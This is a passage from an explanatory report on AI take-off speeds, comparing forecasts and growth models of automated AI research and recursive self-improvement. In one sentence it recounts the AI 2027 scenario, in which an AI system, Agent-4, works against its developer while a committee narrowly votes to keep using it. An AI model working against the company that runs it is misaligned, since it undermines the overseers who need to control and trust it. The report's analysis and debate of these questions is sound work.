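Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up programming about a hundredfold, but research as a whole only about fivefold. To get the research figure, they multiplied guesses for separate gains, such as wasting less computing power and moving all the chips to whichever team needed them most. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

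The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25 after two other methods gave 26 and 24. One of those methods started from researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no extra chips, and so have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this shortage would reduce the 30-fold gain to sevenfold, then adjusted for the number of copies, their higher skill and their lack of diversity. The guess drew on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, where research depends more on computing power.

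The higher multipliers have even less evidence behind them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher, rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and better choice of experiments accounted for 3.25 of that. They place a superintelligent AI researcher two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so they raised the multiplier from 25 to 250.

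This assumes that a difference among human researchers repeats twice beyond the best of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that a few people are much better than the rest at choosing experiments, and that nothing suggests human ability ends just below the limit. Their argument supports some room for improvement, but it doesn't establish whether the next gain is tenfold or twofold. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

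Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected the earlier steps to take longer. Their combined median for going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher was about half a year. For the next step, three of them gave a combined median of one year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate.

### How the forecasts have changed

In a note added in November 2025, AI Futures Project explained that the scenario's dates were somewhat earlier than its authors' median forecasts. When the scenario appeared, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030.

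During 2025, the forecasts shifted to later dates. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* records that Lifland changed the model in May in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines moderately. Further changes in July made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, replaced both the timelines model and the take-off model. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before that point.

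A later start doesn't rule out a fast take-off, but Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in the original scenario that it would be a reason to expect a slower one. If getting from today's models to a superhuman coder takes longer than expected, the steps after that are probably harder too.

### What the conclusion depends on

A take-off within weeks or months needs all of the following:

- AI can do an AI researcher's whole job, including deciding what is worth trying.
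- A huge number of fast copies gets far more research done than a small number.
- The copies make many times as much progress as people would with the same computing power for experiments.
- Improvements don't become harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better at finding them.
- New versions arrive within weeks.
- Nobody deliberately stops or slows the process.

Later sections test all of these except the last, which depends on political and company decisions. Yudkowsky set that question aside by assuming that nobody would interfere. In the scenario, evidence emerges that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee votes only six to four to keep using it. The scenario also has an ending in which OpenBrain slows down.

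The scenario assumes very short gaps between versions. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, but Agent-4 has a new design and needs a full training run of about three weeks. That estimate assumes the company has computing power equal to 100 million H100 chips, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's own take-off forecast gives it only about 10 million in 2027. With 10 million, the same run would take nearly four months even if the company used all its chips, and Agent-4 could hardly follow Agent-3 as quickly as the scenario requires.

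## The view that progress would speed up over a year or more

Other researchers expect the same feedback loop but think it would take many months to build up. They think AI could fit several years of progress into about one, with changes on a scale of weeks coming only towards the end, if at all. They start from records of past AI research and ask how much more effort each improvement took than the one before, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need for each remaining step.

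Davidson (2023) gave an early version of this view in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measured AI progress by "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of it. In a simple calculation, human investment alone closed that gap in about eight years. He then ran a simulation many times with different assumptions, letting AI speed up research on software and chips, and arrived at a median forecast of about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth more than twelve years.

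The simulation's median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2043, which may be too late. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate recent trends to AI that can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, although that is a narrower milestone. The later models start on the day AI can do all of AI research and calculate what happens next, without estimating when that day will come.

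### A race between workforce and difficulty

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

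Improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the two researchers need three papers, which they finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Progress speeds up even though improvements are still getting harder to find, because the workforce doubles each time while the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

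In the accelerating case, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. Any number of these doublings would take less than eight months in total, so the example, taken literally, implies that the software would become infinitely good within eight months. That can't happen, so the example must stop describing reality at some point, and so must the more general model behind it.

### The growth equation

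Economists use that model to study how research raises productivity, and often call it the Jones model after Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI as follows:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- **A** is software quality, or how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of computing power yields. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- **E** is research effort, measured as an effective number of researchers.
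- **λ** (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make it less than twice as fast.
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The higher it is, the faster they get harder.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, E rises in proportion to A, because better software lets each copy run on less compute.

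Chan and colleagues assume that software that makes the copies more capable has the same effect, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. With it, E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is another constant. The exponent is positive if λ is larger than β, which means that r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The growth rate then rises as the software gets better. If r is exactly 1, software improves by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, it still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

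Another way to read r is as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This makes it possible to estimate r before AI can do the research. If a field doubles its total effort and its software becomes four times as good, r is 2.

### Ten times the pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

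They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of training. For growth to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine and add up the doublings:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year's progress at the old pace takes about five weeks.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since full automation | Software quality compared with the start |
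|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32 times |
| 7th | Just under 4 weeks | 16 months | 128 times |
| 9th | About 2 weeks | 17 months | 512 times |

For most of this time, an observer might not notice anything dramatic. Software doubles between three and four times in the first year, compared with between two and three times at the old pace. In the model, doublings take only weeks at the very end, when the ninth takes about two weeks.

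After that, the example soon gives impossible results. If each doubling still took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many more would fit into the seven weeks after the ninth. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. The example therefore shows how an acceleration could build up, but not how far it would go.

The 17 months also depend on λ and β separately, while r depends only on their ratio, so r can be used to estimate whether progress would accelerate but not how soon. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, although crowding among researchers should make it less than double. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and growth would take about three years to become ten times as fast.

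### What past research implies about r

The values in that example are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort, and took software quality from existing estimates of how quickly each field had become more efficient. They then fitted λ and β to both trends.

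The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is very large. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there are consistent with progress either slowing down or speeding up.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume steady progress. They also warn that the data can't determine λ and β individually, and call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

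Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's research inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, so research inputs as a whole grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled annually. That makes r about 0.96, slightly below the threshold, although this method leaves out the outside research that OpenAI drew on.

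The most serious problem is that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the apparent software progress may have come from this growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Without growing computing power, researchers might have got much less out of it. In a software-driven intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays roughly constant, so r could be lower than the historical figures suggest.

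Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two thirds of what goes into research, and only the amount of labour grows, the effective value of r is a third of the estimate. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to about 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would fade in all three fields. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how well AI researchers could manage without more computing power for experiments.

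Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most leave out post-training and better tools, which have improved models a great deal. They also treat a more capable copy as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, gains in capability are worth more than the equation implies.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They then asked whether today's AI speeds up research enough to sustain the loop by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, so each point must make AI research about 15% more productive to produce another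 1% gain. They estimated that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The loop was therefore not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They describe their figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it applies to a time when people still did much of the work.

### What different values of r would mean

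Eth and Davidson looked at a wider set of fields. Their main figure is Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch AI estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson thought that post-training and gains in capability might each double the figure for AI, so their best guess was an r of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because in their scenario the hardware stops growing.

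Outcomes within that range differ widely. Eth and Davidson think that full automation might shorten the doubling time of AI software from about six months to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still gets about 30 times better in just under a year, even though progress is slowing. They consider this roughly comparable to recent growth in the capacity of leading AI systems, including gains from more and better chips.

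If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. This would be a fast take-off, but it requires an r above their adjusted range. At the top of that range, where r is 2, the four doublings take 21, 15, 11 and 7.5 days. These figures leave out crowding among researchers, which would make both the slowing and the acceleration more gradual.

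Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody deliberately prevented it. They had not yet quantified its size.

### The odds of three or ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden did so a little over four months later, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies that think 30 times as fast, and its computing power then stays constant. They ran a simulation many times, drawing four numbers at random each time from the ranges below.

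| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort at the start, adjusted for fixed experiment compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its ceiling | 10⁶ times | 10¹¹ times | 10¹⁶ times |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

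The immediate speed-up is the jump in pace when the copies start work. Chan and colleagues leave this out of their example, which starts at today's pace. Davidson and Houlden drew partly on a survey of five researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, averaging about 5. If software accounts for half of that progress, software alone would have to speed up about tenfold to reach that average. Other methods gave 15 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

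To estimate the returns, they started from the 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable copies, then raised it to about 4 to account for post-training. They lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes possible. They then lowered it to 1.2 because improvements would be harder to find by 2030. Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and cutting the result by another sixth would bring it to the threshold of 1.

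The ceiling is the best that software could do with a given amount of computing power. There must be a ceiling, because no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. In the simulation, each doubling of software lowers the returns by a fixed amount, so that they reach zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating much earlier, when the returns fall below 1. If the returns start at 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling. In the median case, where the ceiling is eleven tenfold improvements away, that is after slightly less than two of them.

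Davidson and Houlden used the human brain to guess how far software is from its efficiency limit. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸ operations, while a person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Software could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They allowed for a range of 100 to a million times.

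Davidson and Houlden added a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion because human learning is probably far from perfect. People don't live long enough to take in much data, and they spend only part of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling a massive uncertainty, and the gains they allow for are much larger than any on record. In the best documented case they mention, the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved a hundredfold in three years.

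The simulation gave these odds:

| Progress at the recent pace, from chips and software together | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60% and 20%, and say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. A similar leap within a year, starting from AI that already matches expert researchers, would probably produce AI well beyond people in many fields. Davidson and Houlden ruled out progress averaging 30 times the recent pace over a whole year, unless AI found a radically different way to make progress.

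The one-year odds depend mostly on the guess about the immediate speed-up. Software produced only half of recent progress in this model, so making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden chose a range for the immediate speed-up of 2 to 32, with every doubling equally likely, which makes it at least sixfold about 60% of the time. Ten years of progress requires a factor of 20, which happens about 17% of the time. These figures almost exactly match the full simulation's, so over a year, the runs in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows down or nears the ceiling must roughly cancel out.

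The feedback loop matters more over four months. To fit three years of progress into that time, software has to improve 18 times as fast as before. The immediate speed-up alone would achieve this in about 21% of runs, but in the simulation it happens in 41%.

A fast take-off is still possible in this model. If we add an eightfold jump to Chan and colleagues' example, the 17 months shrink to about nine weeks. With a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, the three years shrink to between four and five months. Davidson and Houlden also estimated a chance of about 20% that progress would be even faster than in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast. The two groups disagree mainly about how likely such speeds are and how long progress can keep accelerating before improvements become too hard to find.

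Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rose to 32%, presumably because this version starts with higher returns and more room below the ceiling. In another version, the company has to train each new model from scratch. The odds stayed almost the same, but only because the simulation shortens training runs whenever progress speeds up. In the simulation, software also improves continuously, although real models arrive one version at a time.

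## The view that self-improvement will not run away

Most people who doubt that self-improvement will run away accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research, and some expect very rapid progress. They argue that each improvement helps too little with the next, so self-improvement would fade without a growing supply of chips, money and people. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger for self-improvement to sustain itself.

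### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the pace of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for four decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

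With a constant number of researchers, the stock of ideas grows by a smaller percentage over time. One reason is that a steady percentage gain means a larger absolute gain each time. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% larger stock of ideas speeds up the discovery of new ones by well under 1%.

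AI research seems to follow the same pattern. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen expected a "complexity brake", in which every advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that friction and repetition grow as a company puts more agents on a problem.

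But the chip figures also support the view that self-improvement could run away. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings of the result. If the number of chip researchers had automatically grown in proportion to the improvement in chips, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting harder to find. For AI software, estimates of this ratio of result doublings to effort doublings, called r, are much closer to 1, the threshold for acceleration.

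### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They stress that automating all of AI research would not guarantee this. The condition is:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

- **Return to research** is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1.
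- **Response of research to capability** is the percentage increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about it.
- **Response of capability to software efficiency** is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

The threshold of 15% a point follows from these values, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. After software efficiency triples, the next tripling will take as long as the last only if research effort also triples. The 7 points gained must therefore triple the effort by themselves, which they roughly do at 15% a point.

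The estimate of 9% for recent progress falls short of this. It covers the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start and a fourfold speed-up at the end, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. At that rate, 7 points would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold. The product of the three terms is about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong. The true gap is probably wider, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

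Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training depends on two processes that each take half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI improves that process until it needs almost no computing power, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stalls. Some methods also have little room to improve. For example, if the low-level programs that run on the chips already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, further work can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

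They also list the data they would need from AI companies:

- how quickly software efficiency has grown, since the computing power used to train models released after 2024 is uncertain
- how research spending divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, with no public figures at all for the last of these
- how much AI contributes to research, for example the share of technical advances it produces

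A randomised trial could measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show how far extra staff can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

People who expect acceleration can point out that 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the software one but adds to it.

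### Naam's estimate

Naam gave a more pessimistic estimate in September. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. In the types between these, AI works with increasing independence but still faces diminishing returns. He expects fully autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

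Naam's evidence comes largely from OpenAI's internal records, which show agents doing much worse on real research than on benchmarks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. For the same 80% success rate, METR had estimated a task length of three hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its coding benchmark, and the AI 2027 scenario implied about 11 hours for leading models by July 2026. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

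Naam's 80% standard makes the agents look especially weak. Their success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a 50% standard would have given a much longer limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the agents could complete, without help, 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Still, fully automated research requires completing many such tasks in sequence, and an agent that fails at half of them needs people to notice and correct its failures.

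Naam also argues that extra AI activity produces little extra research. In the October sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI had risen 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran had risen only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

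This comparison probably exaggerates the waste, because the typical researcher had used agents very little before the 124-fold rise. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days for every day of human labour. If they had done almost nothing at the start, total working time roughly quadrupled while the number of experiments rose by 60%. That still suggests strongly diminishing returns, but much less extreme ones. Agents might also help researchers choose better experiments, which a count would miss. On the other hand, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that computing power became more available over the same period, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

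Naam also points to diminishing returns from both training and thinking time, which mean that each further gain takes more resources than the last. He notes that Anthropic itself says more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If so, some of AI's help goes into keeping progress steady as the work gets harder. In September he saw no sign that progress had sped up. However, Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes a later METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

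Naam concludes from this kind of evidence that the loop has only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it needs, though he calls the calibration tentative. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, that corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2. If the other two terms keep their values, each point on the index adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The 16 points between the two Claude models would then have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain.

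Naam's range is therefore plausible if research productivity has risen about as much as OpenAI's count of experiments, but other answers are plausible too. The table shows the product for different assumptions about productivity and the growth of software efficiency, with research effort still tripling each year. Published estimates of software efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training in small models, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that improve a model.

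| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Research 1.6 times as productive after 16 points | Twice as productive | Four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the bottom right-hand case passes the threshold of 1. The most favourable case is about 17 times as strong as the least favourable one, so the answer depends mainly on two quantities that nobody outside the companies can measure well. Faster growth in research effort would lower every number. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say how large the share was.

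The most important reply is that all these figures describe research in which people still do essential work. If AI did all the work, every 1% gain in software efficiency might supply 1% more effective researchers. The last two terms of the condition would then multiply to 1, and the strength of the loop would equal the return to research, which is also about 1, or five to ten times the strength Naam measured. Limited experiment compute could lower it well below 1, while better post-training could raise it above 1. Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue that full automation could overcome diminishing returns. Naam correctly replies that diminishing returns don't disappear when AI does all the work, but his measurement of today's loop doesn't show how strong they would be then.

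The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He compares AI research to mathematics, where in about three years models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He also calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. The comparison with mathematics is a good reason not to assume that today's success rates will stay the same. The factor of 50 is weaker evidence because it measures only the amount of work, and Naam argues that much more work may produce only slightly more progress.

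### Many small contributions

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements, made by people and firms across an economy who copy from and trade with one another. He thought a capable AI would likewise depend on a large stock of accumulated knowledge and tools, with no single insight responsible for most of its ability. For one system to race ahead, it would have to improve itself faster than everyone else combined could improve their systems. Hanson considered it much more likely that many AI systems would advance together.

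Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, made a related argument in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel. He thinks talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more power, but growth also depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and on people moving to cities. In the same way, very capable AI would be only one of many things an economic transformation needs.

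Mass copying weakens Hanson's objection, because one company could contain something like an economy's worth of researchers. If progress consists of many small improvements, a large, tireless workforce might be what a company needs to find them. Patel describes AI research as a search for easy gains that rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

Besiroglu's point applies more to economic growth than to the software loop, which could speed up before farms or courts changed. But AI companies still get their chips from other firms and many of their ideas from outside researchers. A company that got far ahead would have to find most of its later ideas itself.

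### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what is supposed to improve itself. A model needs something to set it tasks, judge its answers and use those judgements to change its weights. People have done much of this so far, and to automate any part of it, a company needs a signal good enough to replace their judgement.

Such signals are easy to find for programs and mathematical problems, because a computer can check the answers. Salvaggio accepts that training on these checks has made models much better at programming, but argues that this doesn't mean they have gained the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He also points out that many instances of a model share the same training, while a self-improving system needs varied input. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker,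 which soon produces only noise.

His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design and run their own studies without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but failed badly at the rest. They didn't respond properly to feedback, and they carried on with approaches that had plainly failed.

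But the loop doesn't have to be closed in the way Salvaggio describes. When copies train a small model and measure its performance, they get information that wasn't in their weights. A company can also add new data, use several different models or let its staff redirect the work. Acceleration also doesn't require a single "self", since a whole company, with its models, chips and employees, can meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if better models sufficiently increase the research it gets done.

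Patel replies that AI research has checkable results, like those that let models practise mathematics and programming thousands of times. This is convincing for work with a clear measure of success, such as making a training run cheaper, but less so for choosing which questions to study, because researchers may need months to find out whether they chose well. OpenAI's records up to August 2026 show agents contributing at many stages of research, but Help Net Security reports that they were still rarely used for high-level planning.

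## Does research speed up in proportion to the number of copies?

If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally able AI copies, it would have 10,000 times as many researchers, but it almost certainly wouldn't make progress 10,000 times as fast. Two copies may have the same idea and test it separately. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so they may all overlook the same option. They need time and tokens to read and check one another's results, and there is more to read as the team grows. Some steps also have to wait for others, such as an experiment whose design depends on the result of an earlier one.

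The growth equation represents all of this by a single number, λ. If λ is 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large makes progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast.

| λ | Pace with 100 times as many researchers | Pace with 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 1,600 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.4 | 630 times | 400,000 times |

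With a λ of 0.5 and 20 million copies, the average copy adds only a hundredth of what each human researcher did, but the company still makes a year's progress in less than four days. So take-off can be fast even if most of the effort is wasted. Aschenbrenner's argument, in which a million-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress tenfold, requires a λ of only about 0.17.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after this first jump depends on r. Estimates of r compare the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort, so they already reflect the effects of past crowding. They will be too high if crowding gets worse once the workforce is thousands of times larger than any on record.

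### Why some estimates put λ above 1

In Chan and colleagues' example, λ is 1.40. At that value, 10,000 times as many researchers would make a year's progress in about 80 seconds.

The value comes from a weakness in Ho and Whitfill's data. When software quality and research effort both grow steadily, the equation requires that

β × growth rate of software quality = λ × growth rate of research effort.

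The two growth rates therefore determine the ratio of λ to β but neither number separately. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits no better than a λ of 0.70 with a β of about 0.5. The choice between such pairs depends mostly on the statistical method's assumptions, which Ho and Whitfill deliberately kept broad. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which uses the same method, describes it as updating on a single data point. These data don't show that a larger workforce gained more from specialisation than it lost to crowding, though that is possible in principle.

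Computer chess has much better records. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test each proposed change and estimate how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI used the number of tests and the resulting gains to estimate an r of about 0.8 for chess. It gave this estimate more weight than its higher estimates for other software. The chess estimate may still leave out some crowding, because counting tests misses any effort that developers duplicate before they submit a change.

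### A ceiling on useful copies

Even with a low λ, the equation implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked if it had enough researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. If they had an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and the factory could make use of more engineers.

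Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and putting the results together. This adds a parameter to the standard model: how quickly technological progress raises the ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. There are three possible outcomes:

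- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In a simplified calculation, suppose the ceiling rises by p% when software quality rises by 1%. If p is below 1 and the company has reached the ceiling, the useful workforce grows more slowly than the number of copies, and progress accelerates only if r × p is above 1. With the r of 1.39 from Chan and colleagues' example, p has to be above 0.72. If p is 0.8, each doubling of software quality takes about 93% as long as the last, compared with 76% in the original example. Growth then takes about four and a half years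 to become ten times as fast, compared with 17 months without the ceiling.

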